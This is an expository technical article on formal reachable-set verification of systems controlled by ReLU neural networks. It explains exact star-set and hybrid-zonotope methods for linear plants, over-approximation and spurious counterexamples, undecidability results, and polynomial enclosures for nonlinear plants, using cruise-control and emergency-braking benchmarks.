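# Reachable-set verification of ReLU-controlled systems and the problem of spurious counterexamples

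## The closed loop, its reachable set and the safety question

Reachable-set verification is a method for proving mathematically that a controlled physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, will stay out of dangerous states. A program computes all the states the system could occupy over some period, from every permitted starting point, and checks whether any are dangerous. The idea is old in control theory, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites work on it from 1971. Around 2018, researchers began to extend it to systems controlled by neural networks.

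A program can rarely compute the exact set of reachable states, so it computes a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may be able to reach that state, or the approximation may have added it. An unsafe state in the larger set that the system cannot reach is called a spurious counterexample.

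### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control has all the parts of the problem. A car carries a radar that measures the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. On a clear road, the following car drives at a speed the driver has set, and behind a slower car it keeps a safe distance. A neural network decides how hard to accelerate or brake. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this set-up to demonstrate the verification tool of the same name. The set-up is now one of 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between such tools, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

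The **plant** is the physical system under control, which in this case means both cars. Its state consists of six numbers, the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car, and each car obeys

ẋ = v,  v̇ = a,  ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001 v²

where a dot marks a rate of change and c is the commanded acceleration. The last term stands for air drag, and because it contains a square the plant is nonlinear.

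The **controller** is the network. Every 0.1 seconds, it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed, and returns a value of c for the following car. The car holds that command until the next reading, an arrangement engineers call sample-and-hold. Each cycle is a **control step**. The plant and the controller feed each other, and together they form the **closed-loop system**.

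At time zero the lead car starts to brake, with c = −2. It is between 90 and 110 metres along the road, moving at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car is between 10 and 11 metres along, moving at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. These ranges, with both accelerations at zero, make up the **initial set**. The **horizon**, the length of time examined, is 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. The **unsafe set** contains every state in which the distance between the cars is less than 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the following car's speed, so a state can be unsafe without a collision. At 30 metres per second the threshold is 52 metres. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, so every run begins safely.

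### What a ReLU network computes

ReLU is short for rectified linear unit, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. It became the most common activation function in neural networks, according to Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. Each layer of a ReLU network applies an affine map to its input, which means that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and then applies max(0, x) to every entry of the result. The last layer usually omits the max. With one hidden layer the whole network is

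N(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and a deeper network repeats the inner part.

Such a function is piecewise linear. For any given input, each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its value through unchanged. As long as that on-off pattern stays the same, the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself an affine map. Each neuron's on or off condition is a linear inequality, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a convex polytope, a region with flat faces. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes the network as a division of the input space into such polytopes, with one affine map for each. The function has finitely many pieces and no jumps, as *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) also notes.

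A ReLU network is piecewise linear, as an example with two neurons shows. The function N(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger x, so its graph is three straight pieces joined at their ends. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons. If all 100 neurons are ReLUs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, though far fewer can actually occur. Each linear piece is trivial to analyse, but analysing all of them is laborious because there are so many.

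### The loop equation and the reachable set

Write x(k) for the state at the k-th reading, N for the network, and f for what the plant does over one control step. The closed loop is then

x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k))).

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define the system in this way, as a plant and a network that take turns. (For the cruise controller, N has to include the subtractions that turn two positions into a distance and two speeds into a relative speed. These are linear and do no harm.)

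A real plant also moves between readings. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, give the continuous-time version,

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), N(x(tₖ)))  for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

where f now stands for the rate of change and tₖ is the time of the latest reading. Their reason for the hold is practical: a network needs some time to compute its output. The command is therefore always slightly out of date, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres before the next one arrives. The constant command is easy to handle in a computation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) treats it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, which leaves an ordinary differential equation without any outside input for the length of the control step.

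The **reachable set** R(k) contains every state that the closed loop can occupy at step k from some start in the initial set X₀. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, defines it by a recursion that pushes the whole set through the loop at once:

R(0) = X₀,  R(k+1) = { f(x, N(x)) : x ∈ R(k) }.

In continuous time one takes the states at all instants up to the horizon, so that a violation between two readings counts as well. If U is the unsafe set, the system is safe exactly when

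R(k) ∩ U = ∅  for every k up to the horizon.

For cruise control, this means that no starting positions and speeds in the permitted ranges ever lead to a gap smaller than the required one.

### Why test runs and network checks fall short

Simulation takes much less computation than any method that works with sets. An engineer picks a starting state, runs the equations forward and watches the gap. A single unsafe run refutes safety, provided that the simulation's numerical error is too small to matter, but safe runs prove very little because the initial set contains infinitely many starting states and the tests cover only finitely many. Everett points out that sampled trajectories can miss reachable states.

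The network and the plant are both continuous, so nearby starts lead to nearby runs. A proof based on this fact needs a guaranteed bound on how far the runs can drift apart, valid for every start in the neighbourhood of the tested one. Computing such a bound is already a form of reachability analysis.

The gap between tests and proof appears in practice with ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance and one of the most popular benchmarks for network verification. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) began as an attempt to prove the closed loop safe, but found near mid-air collisions even with ideal sensors and manoeuvres. These collisions occurred at more extreme velocities than those found by random simulation.

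Much of the earlier work on ACAS Xu was open-loop verification, which examines a network in isolation. A typical result is that the output stays within a given range for all inputs in another range. Such a result does not cover how the plant responds to the output, or how the output affects the network's next input in a closed loop.

Tran and colleagues connected their cruise-control network to two plants. One was linear, in discrete time and without drag, and the network had been trained on it. The other was continuous and included the small drag term. The scenario was harsher than the 2026 benchmark, with a braking command of −5 and a lead car only about 60 metres ahead. With the linear plant, the loop was safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 metres per second and unsafe when it started at 24 to 27. With the continuous plant, it was unsafe in all six speed ranges. Since the network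 was the same, no property of the network alone could distinguish the safe loops from the unsafe ones.

### Proof from a larger set

A program can compute the reachable set exactly in some cases, mainly when the plant is linear. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the safety question is undecidable for nonlinear plants whatever the controller, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every instance. Verifiers therefore compute an **over-approximation**, a set R⁺(k) that contains R(k) and possibly other states. As long as the computation never omits a state that the loop could reach, the containment carries over from each control step to the next.

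Safety follows if R⁺(k) has no state in common with U, because R(k) is a subset of R⁺(k) and so has none in common with U either. Xiang and Johnson state this as a lemma.

If the computed set overlaps U, the overlap does not show whether the loop is safe, unless the set lies wholly inside U, in which case every run is in U at that moment. Suppose that at some moment the true margin in the cruise scenario, the actual gap minus the required gap, lies between 3 and 9 metres across all runs. A computed range of 1 to 12 metres proves safety at that moment. A computed range of −2 to 14 metres is inconclusive, even though the cars are just as safe, because the same range could come from a loop whose true margin runs from −1 to 13 metres and which violates the requirement.

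A method is **sound** if its proofs of safety are always correct. It is **complete** if it always produces either a proof or a real counterexample, which consists of an initial state and its trajectory into the unsafe set. Methods that over-approximate the reachable set are sound but not complete.

Part of that loss is unavoidable. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that it is undecidable whether a loop ever reaches a given set when the number of steps is unlimited. This holds even if the plant just returns the network's output as the next state, there is a single initial state, and the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. In their construction, the network carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a very primitive computer, at each step, so the loop runs the machine's program. Deciding whether the loop reaches the target would then decide whether an arbitrary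 program halts, which no algorithm can do. This barrier disappears for such a simple plant when the horizon is finite, because a ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, and a program can track those for a fixed number of steps.

The results in ARCH-COMP take one of three values. **Verified** means the tool has proved the specification, **falsified** means it has shown a real violation, and **unknown** means it has done neither. An overlap between an over-approximation and the unsafe set is only enough for "unknown", so the algorithm of Xiang and Johnson returns only "safe" or "uncertain". To falsify a specification, a tool has to find an actual run that violates it. NNV searches for one when its computed set overlaps the unsafe set. In the cruise-control study, it simulated the system from 1,000 random starts and returned "unknown" if none of them produced a violation.

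### Avoiding a set and reaching a set

The cruise-control requirement is an avoid specification. Other tasks require the system to reach a set of target states. In ARCH-COMP's unicycle benchmark, for example, a simple car model must reach a small range of positions, headings and speeds within 10 seconds.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the avoid and reach properties formally. The avoid property holds if no trajectory meets an unsafe state. The reach property holds if every initial state leads into the goal set G at some step, which may differ between initial states. Tools often apply a simpler test at one chosen step. In Everett's version, the computed set at the final step K must lie entirely inside the goal, R⁺(K) ⊆ G. The computed set contains the true one, so the true set then lies inside the goal too. Partial overlap is not enough, because real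 trajectories may end in the part outside the goal. The test is stricter than the definition, since it rejects a system whose trajectories all pass through the goal but at different steps.

Surplus causes more trouble in a reach problem, where the computed set must fit inside the goal on every side, than in an avoid problem, where only the surplus on the side of the unsafe set matters. For the unicycle, simulations with the tool JuliaReach showed the car entering the goal only at the last moment. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach's developers proved inclusion by splitting the initial set into 21 boxes and evaluating the result at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the final time interval.

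### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

A program needs a finite description of a set with infinitely many points, and which description it uses affects how much surplus is added. A **box** gives each coordinate a lower and an upper bound, like the initial set in the cruise scenario. It cannot express a relation between coordinates, for example that the faster car is always further ahead.

A **zonotope** consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called generators, where each weight ranges freely between −1 and 1. It can lean and stretch in any direction but is always symmetric about its centre. A **star set** also has a centre and weighted vectors, but its weights can be subject to any linear constraints, so it can represent any polytope. This suits ReLU networks, because a program can cut a star set at the point where a neuron switches on by adding just one constraint. Star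 sets are more precise than zonotopes but take longer to compute. Tran and colleagues tested one safety property on 45 ACAS Xu networks and proved it for 29 networks in 52 seconds with approximate star sets, and for 2 networks in 3 seconds with zonotopes.

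## Exact reachable sets when the plant is linear

A program can compute the reachable set without any surplus if the controller is a ReLU network, the plant is linear and runs in discrete time, and the horizon is finite. Such a plant obeys

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

where A and B are fixed matrices and u(k) is the controller's output. Within each linear piece of the controller, the whole loop is then an affine map. Affine maps turn polytopes into polytopes. If the initial set is a polytope, the reachable set after any fixed number of steps is therefore a finite union of polytopes, and the task is to find them all.

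### The star-set algorithm

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, find them with star sets. Written out, a star set is

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Dα ≤ e }

where c is the centre, the v's are the basis vectors, and the weights α obey the linear inequalities Dα ≤ e. A rectangle, for example, has its midpoint as c, one vector along each axis, and weights between −1 and 1.

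Two operations on star sets are cheap. To apply an affine map x ↦ Wx + b, the program replaces c with Wc + b and each v with Wv, and leaves the inequalities alone. To intersect the star with a half-space h·x ≤ g, it keeps the centre and the vectors and adds one inequality on the weights:

(h·v₁)α₁ + … + (h·vₘ)αₘ ≤ g − h·c

An earlier method stored the same sets as ordinary polyhedra, and there the affine map was the most expensive step.

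To push a star through a layer of the network, the program first applies the layer's weights and biases, which is an affine map. Then, for one neuron at a time, it finds the smallest and largest input over the star by solving linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints). If the input is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If it is never positive, the program sets that coordinate to zero, which is also an affine map. If both signs occur, the program splits the star where the input is zero, leaves the non-negative part unchanged, and sets the coordinate to zero in the other part. Each part then goes on to the next neuron independently, so the program can process many parts in parallel. After the last layer, the union of all the parts is exactly the set of control values that the network can produce.

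The next state depends on the control value and also on the state that caused it, so the program has to keep the two together. Star sets do this through their weights. None of the operations above replaces the weights with new ones, so a single choice of α picks out a state c + Vα and also the control value c′ + V′α that the network returns for that state. (V and V′ are the matrices whose columns are the basis vectors.) The next state is then

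(Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α

subject to the inequalities of that control piece. These inequalities contain all those of the original state set plus the cuts made inside the network, so they admit only the states that lead to this piece.

A simpler program might compute the set of states and the set of control values separately, then add every member of one to every member of the other. This would pair some states with control values that never occur with them, such as a fast car with the braking command for a slow one. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) points out that the sum over-approximates the reachable set.

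### A worked example

Take a plant and a controller with one number each:

x(1) = x(0) + u,  u = −½ max(0, x(0)),  −1 ≤ x(0) ≤ 1

The controller moves positive states halfway to zero and leaves negative states unchanged. The initial star has centre 0, a single basis vector 1 and a weight α between −1 and 1, so x(0) = α. The only neuron receives inputs of both signs, so the program splits the star at zero.

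- For −1 ≤ α < 0, the control is u = 0 and the next state is x(1) = α. This piece covers [−1, 0).
- For 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, the control is u = −α/2 and the next state is x(1) = α/2. This piece covers [0, 0.5].

The exact reachable set after one step is the union, [−1, 0.5]. Adding the range of states to the range of controls would have given [−1.5, 1].

Now suppose that every state with x(1) ≥ 0.4 is unsafe. In the negative piece, this would require α ≥ 0.4, which is impossible because α < 0. In the other piece, it requires α/2 ≥ 0.4, or α ≥ 0.8. Since α is the initial state, the unsafe initial states are exactly those in [0.8, 1].

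### Complete sets of counterexamples

The same calculation works in any dimension and for any fixed number of steps. The program adds the inequalities of the unsafe set to those of each final piece. If no weights satisfy all of them, the piece is safe. If some do, the program substitutes them into the formula for the initial star to get a polytope of initial states that all lead to a violation. Together, these polytopes contain all the unsafe initial states.

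Exact analysis is therefore both sound and complete up to the horizon. According to Tran and colleagues' 2020 description of NNV, the tool's exact solver returns either "safe", or "unsafe" with a set of counterexamples. It never has to return "unknown", and its counterexamples cannot be spurious. For the unsafe cruise-control loops with a linear plant, the exact method can construct the whole set of initial states that lead to a violation.

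### How the pieces multiply

Each undecided neuron can double the number of pieces. With m undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵐ pieces after one step, and each can split again at the next step, so the bound after k steps is 2ᵐᵏ. Ten undecided neurons and five steps allow about 10¹⁵ pieces.

The actual number is usually far smaller, because most on-off patterns are impossible or never occur in the region of interest. In the worked example it stays at two. After the first step, one piece is negative everywhere and the other is negative nowhere, so neither splits again, and the reachable set after k steps is [−1, 2⁻ᵏ]. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with 40 ReLUs, trained to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂) on a square, in which 829 of roughly a trillion conceivable patterns occurred.

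The problem is still hard in the worst case, even for one pass through the network. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a result by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in one polyhedron leads to an output in another. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time. Other exact methods have the same difficulty. One encodes the loop with a linear plant as a logical formula and is also sound and complete. Tran and colleagues report that it usually reached its one-hour limit when no counterexample existed, and verified only 3 of 17 controllers.

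Tools therefore merge the pieces after each step into one larger set. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces, but finding it for many polytopes takes a lot of computation. Tran and colleagues instead use the interval hull, the smallest box around the pieces, which requires solving only a series of linear programs.

Merging can make the reachable set inexact even though the plant is linear and the network analysis is exact. Suppose the reachable set consists of two line segments, one from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and one from (1, 1) to (2, 0). The convex hull is the whole triangle beneath them. The interval hull is a box 2 wide and 1 high that contains the unreachable point (0, 1). The box also has new weights that are unconnected to the initial state. If a later set overlaps the unsafe set, the tool can trace the overlap back only as far as the box, and the verdict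 is again "unknown" until someone finds an actual violation.

### The emergency-braking experiment

Tran and colleagues measured what exactness costs on an emergency-braking system. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, and a neural network decides how hard to brake. The state consists of the distance d and the speed v, and the plant is

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)/15,  v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)/15

where u is the acceleration and each control step lasts 1/15 of a second. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with penalties for collisions and for stopping too far from the obstacle. It has two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLUs. Its output is a braking force, capped at 1, and a second network with 80 neurons converts this force and the current speed into an acceleration.

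The second network takes as input each braking force together with the speed that produced it, so the link between state and control is especially important. Neither the older polyhedron method nor an interval method preserves that link, and their reachable sets became too large to be useful after two steps.

For the comparison, the car started 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The exact method kept every piece, and the approximate method merged them into a box after each step. The computing times, in seconds, were:

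| Control steps | Exact stars | Merged after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.47 | 10.07 |
| 10 | 32.24 | 21.09 |
| 20 | 162.95 | 42.86 |
| 30 | 400.13 | 63.98 |
| 40 | 532.1 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 831 | 104.44 |

Going from 5 steps to 50 made the exact method 67 times slower and the merged method 10 times slower. Merging lost little accuracy in this case. The output bounds were almost identical to the exact ones for the first 45 steps and differed slightly in the last five. However, the system has only two state variables and a small initial set, and a box can fit much more loosely around the pieces in higher dimensions.

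Checking the safety requirement introduced some over-approximation even where the reachable set was exact. At every step, the car must have enough time to stop with full braking before a collision, and the time to collision is a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration. Tran and colleagues used the range of each quantity in the reachable set to compute the worst possible time to collision, then compared it with the longest braking time for any speed in the set. Passing this test proves safety, but failing it does not prove that the system is unsafe. The system passed for 60 steps, or 4 seconds, which is about twice the time needed to stop from 25 metres per second with full braking.

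The highest initial speed they could prove safe over 50 steps was 4 metres per second for initial distances of 10 to 20 metres, 10 for distances of 40 to 50 metres, and 26 for distances of 90 to 100 metres. By their own formula, a car with its brakes fully on needs v²/25 metres to stop, which is only 27 metres at the highest of these speeds. The learned controller brakes much more gently. In one run it took 8.5 seconds to stop from 25.55 metres per second and came to rest 1.88 metres from the obstacle. Gentle braking and the one-sided test probably each account for part of the gap between the full-braking distances and the initial distances. The speeds are limits of what the method could prove, so a faster start is not necessarily unsafe.

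### Hybrid zonotopes

A **hybrid zonotope** describes all the pieces in a single formula, whereas star sets list them one by one. It has a centre and generators like an ordinary zonotope, but some of its weights can only be −1 or 1, and the weights must satisfy linear equations. Each combination of the two-valued weights gives one convex piece, so n such weights can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces.

Hybrid zonotopes suit the ReLU, whose graph consists of two line segments. One two-valued weight selects the segment, and ordinary weights select the point on it. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, used these sets to compute exact reachable sets for linear plants, but the number of weights could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ortiz and colleagues needed only one two-valued weight per neuron. They first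 describe the network as the set of all pairs (x, N(x)). At each step they keep the pairs whose x lies in the current reachable set, then apply the plant's matrices to them. Because every pair holds a state and its own control value, no mismatched combinations arise.

With n neurons, the description gains n two-valued weights per step, so its size grows linearly with the horizon. Checking whether the set contains an unsafe state brings back the combinatorial difficulty, because it requires solving mixed-integer linear programs. These are linear programs in which some variables are restricted to discrete values, and they are NP-hard in general. A network with 100 ReLUs and a horizon of 50 steps would give 5,000 two-valued variables, though a good solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once. Zhang and Xu prove that the loop avoids the unsafe set if and only if none of these programs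 has a solution with weights in the permitted range.

Ortiz and colleagues tried their method on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line and whose acceleration is the control input. The controller had 12 ReLUs, which gave 60 two-valued weights over five steps, but only 8 of the 2⁶⁰ combinations were possible. Each of the 8 corresponds to one region of the initial set, and all starting states in that region follow the same sequence of linear control laws. Every trajectory ended inside the goal, a small square around the origin.

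On small problems, exact computation can be faster than approximation. Zhang and Xu computed two steps of a double integrator exactly in 0.146 seconds. A method based on linear programming took 0.032 seconds, but its set exceeded the exact one by 3.34 times the exact set's size. Splitting the initial set reduced that excess to 0.23 times but raised the time to 2.3 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation, took 109 seconds and had an excess of 0.79 times.

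For larger problems, a program can let some of the two-valued weights take any value from −1 to 1. In Zhang and Xu's construction, relaxing all the weights this way gives the convex hull, while relaxing only a few merges some of the pieces. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) combines selective merging with a method that removes similar neurons from the network. In a test on a ground robot with four state variables and a controller of 100 neurons, five exact steps took 47 seconds. The runs with neurons removed took longer, at 63 and 70 seconds, and gave larger sets.

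Hybrid zonotopes also allow backward analysis, which Tran and colleagues in 2019 had called "almost impossible" for such loops. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, did it exactly for linear plants. They start with the set of pairs (x, N(x)), keep those that the plant sends into the unsafe set, and take their states. In the worked example, going back one step from x(1) ≥ 0.4 gives x(0) ≥ 0.8, and intersecting this with the initial set gives [0.8, 1] again. They argue that working backwards can be more efficient when unsafe states are rare or hard to reach from many initial states.

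### Why the horizon has to be finite

All these methods need a number of steps fixed in advance. Schilling and Zimmermann's undecidability theorem concerns the problem without that restriction. The problem is to decide, given one polyhedron of initial states and another of target states, whether some initial state reaches the target after some number of steps k, where k is not part of the input and has no upper limit.

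The trivial plant in the proof is linear, with A = 0 and B equal to the identity matrix. The theorem therefore covers loops for which star sets and hybrid zonotopes give exact reachable sets.

The two-counter machine that their network imitates follows a numbered list of instructions, which can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. The state of the loop consists of three whole numbers: the current line p and the two counters. For each line ℓ, a small part of the network tests whether p equals ℓ. With h = max(0, p − ℓ + 1), the value

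a = max(0, h − 2 max(0, h − 1))

is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number p. Adding a to a counter then increases it only when the machine is at line ℓ. Subtraction becomes max(0, c − a), where c is the counter, and the jump takes similar arithmetic. The target set contains the states in which p is the number of the final "stop" line. A single hidden layer is enough for the result, although the number of inputs and outputs then grows with the machine's program.

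The initial set in this construction is a single state, so the reachable set at each step is a single point. The set never splits into pieces, and an exact method can easily compute any given step. With a horizon of K steps, the question becomes whether the machine halts within K steps, which a program can answer by running the machine that long. The theorem rules out only an algorithm that settles all future steps for every such loop.

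With a linear plant, a program can still check horizons 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. If the loop is unsafe, the search eventually finds a violation, but if the loop is always safe, the search may never end. This makes reachability semi-decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove the same for a wider class of plants, including those that switch between several linear modes according to their state and control input.

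## Why a nonlinear plant has to be enclosed

The exact methods for linear plants rely on the fact that an affine map turns a polytope into another polytope. Even squaring breaks this property. For example, mapping each x to (x, x²) turns the segment from 0 to 1 into an arc of a parabola. A polytope contains the line segment between any two of its points, but the arc contains no line segments, so the only polytopes that fit inside it are single points. Finitely many points cannot fill the arc, so no finite union of polytopes equals it, and neither star sets nor hybrid zonotopes can represent it exactly.

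A program could store the arc as a formula instead of a polytope, but for a discrete-time plant with quadratic terms, the formula's degree can double at every step and exceed a million after 20 steps. In continuous time there is usually no formula to store, because most nonlinear differential equations have no closed-form solution. Even the equation for a frictionless pendulum has no general solution in elementary functions.

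A program can push a polytope of states through the network and compute the exact control value for every state, but a nonlinear plant then bends the polytope into a curved set. At the next control step, the program has to find the smallest and largest input to each neuron over this set, which linear programs cannot do, and then split the set wherever a neuron switches on. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) point out in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that the reachable sets of nonlinear systems are non-convex in general.

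Verifiers therefore use an **enclosure**, meaning guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a function or trajectory over a region. The computed set contains everything between the bounds, including states the plant cannot reach.

### Two lines around a parabola

The curve y = x² bends upwards. The secant, the straight line through the two endpoints of a stretch of the curve, therefore lies above that stretch, and every tangent lies below it. Between 0 and 1 the secant is y = x, and the tangent at the midpoint is y = x − ¼, so

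x − ¼ ≤ x² ≤ x  for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The band between these lines is a parallelogram, which a program can treat like any other polytope. The band also contains points that are not on the curve. At x = 0 it includes every value from −¼ to 0, although x² is never negative. If negative values were unsafe, the band would give a spurious counterexample.

On a cell of width h centred at m, the secant of y = x² is y = 2mx − m² + h²/4 and the midpoint tangent is y = 2mx − m². These parallel lines have a vertical gap of h²/4, so halving the cell width quarters the gap. Covering the interval from 0 to 1 with one cell gives a gap of 1/4, with two cells 1/16, and with four cells 1/64. Using ten times as many cells makes the enclosure a hundred times tighter, but the program then has ten times as many pieces.

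Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) prove in *OVERT* that the midpoint is the best place for the tangent. The area under a straight line over an interval equals the line's height at the midpoint times the interval's width. The midpoint tangent touches the curve there, while any other tangent passes below the curve at that point and so leaves a larger area between itself and the curve.

The gap is small when the set of states is narrow. In the cruise scenario, the following car's speed starts within a range of 0.2 metres per second, so the gap for v² is 0.01. Multiplying this by the drag coefficient of 0.0001 gives an uncertainty of a millionth of a metre per second cubed in the rate of change of acceleration. A speed range of 20 metres per second would make the uncertainty 10,000 times larger.

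### Linearisation and the Lagrange remainder

Taylor's theorem gives a general bound on the distance between a curve and its tangent. If f has a continuous second derivative, then

f(x) = f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + ½ f″(ξ)(x − c)²

for some ξ between c and x. The last term is the **Lagrange remainder**. The theorem does not provide the value of ξ, but a program can bound f″ over the whole region and so bound the remainder. For x² between 0 and 1 with c = ½, the remainder is (x − ½)², which lies between 0 and ¼. The result is the same band as before, from x − ¼ to x.

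A plant has several variables. Let z collect the state and the control input, and let fᵢ be the rate of change of the i-th state variable. Then

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(c) + Jᵢ(z − c) + ½ (z − c)ᵀ Hᵢ(ξ)(z − c)

where Jᵢ is the row of first derivatives and Hᵢ the matrix of second derivatives. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses such conservative linear approximations as well as polynomial ones, according to Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*. Over a short time step, the linear approximation replaces the plant with a linear one plus an unknown disturbance, whose range covers the remainder. Zonotopes suit this computation. The linear part multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, and the disturbance adds new generators.

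The program has to bound the remainder over all the states that the plant passes through during the time step, but computing those states requires the bound. It can guess a range for the remainder, compute the set of states, and check whether the remainder over that set stays inside the guessed range. If it does not, the program repeats the check with a larger range or a shorter time step.

The error comes from the remainder and grows roughly with the square of the set's width. In one of Sidrane and colleagues' benchmarks, a motor has to hold a pendulum upright, and the pendulum's angle θ from the vertical starts between 1 and 1.2 radians. In that range the second derivative of sin θ is at most 0.932 in size, and θ is never more than 0.1 from the midpoint, so the remainder lies between −0.0047 and 0. If the range were twice as wide, the remainder would be about four times as large.

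The amount of work depends mainly on the number of variables. A plant with n states and m control inputs has n matrices of second derivatives, each with (n + m)² entries. An airplane model with 12 states and 6 inputs, another common benchmark, has 3,888 entries in total, though many of them are repeated or zero.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope around the parabola has to include the space between the arc and its chord, because zonotopes are convex. A **polynomial zonotope** can bend. Its points have the form

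c + m₁(α)g₁ + … + mₕ(α)gₕ + β₁q₁ + … + βᵣqᵣ

where the g's and q's are generators, all the weights α and β range between −1 and 1, and each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers of weights, such as α₁³α₂. If every mᵢ is a single weight, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

This form describes the parabola exactly. With x = ½ + ½α, the arc is

(x, x²) = (½, ¼) + α(½, ½) + α²(0, ¼).

An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the dependence of α² on α. The α² term must be replaced by a separate weight ranging from 0 to 1, which produces the parallelogram again.

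A discrete-time polynomial plant maps one polynomial zonotope exactly to another, but the degree and the number of terms rise at every step. To limit the size, a program moves some terms into the β part, where each weight multiplies only one generator. Kochdumper and Althoff describe computations on the α part as exact but computationally demanding, and those on the β part as fast but often over-approximate. A sine or an exponential is not a polynomial, so the program has to expand it and bound the remainder. For the pendulum's sine between 1 and 1.2 radians, expanding to second order instead of first reduces the remainder from 0.0047 to about 0.00009.

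The memory and time needed depend on how the program stores the terms. Kochdumper and Althoff store only the terms that occur, whereas an earlier version stored a generator for every possible product up to a chosen degree. To represent the product of 19 weights and the tenth power of a 20th weight, the earlier version needs 30,045,015 generators and theirs needs one. For each output coordinate, the time to apply a quadratic map grows roughly with the cube of the dimension, compared with the fourth power in the earlier version.

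Curved sets are also harder to measure and compare. CORA cannot compute the volume of a polynomial zonotope, so Akinwande and colleagues had to estimate volumes by sampling points on a grid. To check whether a polynomial zonotope intersects an unsafe set, a program can first enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one. This is quick, but it adds back points that the curved set excluded.

### Taylor models over a time step

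A **Taylor model** is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) gives the example −0.5x² + 3x + [−0.1, 0.1] for x between −1 and 1, which is a tube of height 0.2 around a curve. A polynomial zonotope can represent the same set. The tools differ because linearisation approximates the plant's rate of change, while a Taylor model approximates the solution itself as a function of the starting state and time.

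Flow*, a program for analysing nonlinear plants, finds the polynomial by Picard iteration. The equation ẋ = f(x) with starting state x₀ is equivalent to

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The program substitutes a guess for x(s) on the right-hand side and integrates to get a better guess. For ẋ = x², the constant guess x₀ gives x₀ + x₀²t, which then gives x₀ + x₀²t + x₀³t² + ⅓x₀⁴t³. The program discards terms above a chosen order.

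The polynomial only approximates the solution, so the program also needs an interval guaranteed to cover the error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* explains how to find one. The program adds a trial interval to the polynomial and runs the iteration once more. If the result stays inside the polynomial plus the trial interval, the true solution does too. If not, the program enlarges the interval and tries again.

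For ẋ = x², with x₀ between 0 and 1 and a time step of 0.1, the polynomial x₀ + x₀²t approximates the solution with an error of at most 0.0111. A trial error interval of [0, 0.005] fails because the iteration returns errors of up to 0.0114. The interval [0, 0.02] is valid because the iteration returns errors of at most 0.0146, and further iterations can tighten it. With a time step of 1, no interval would be valid because the solution that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 1.

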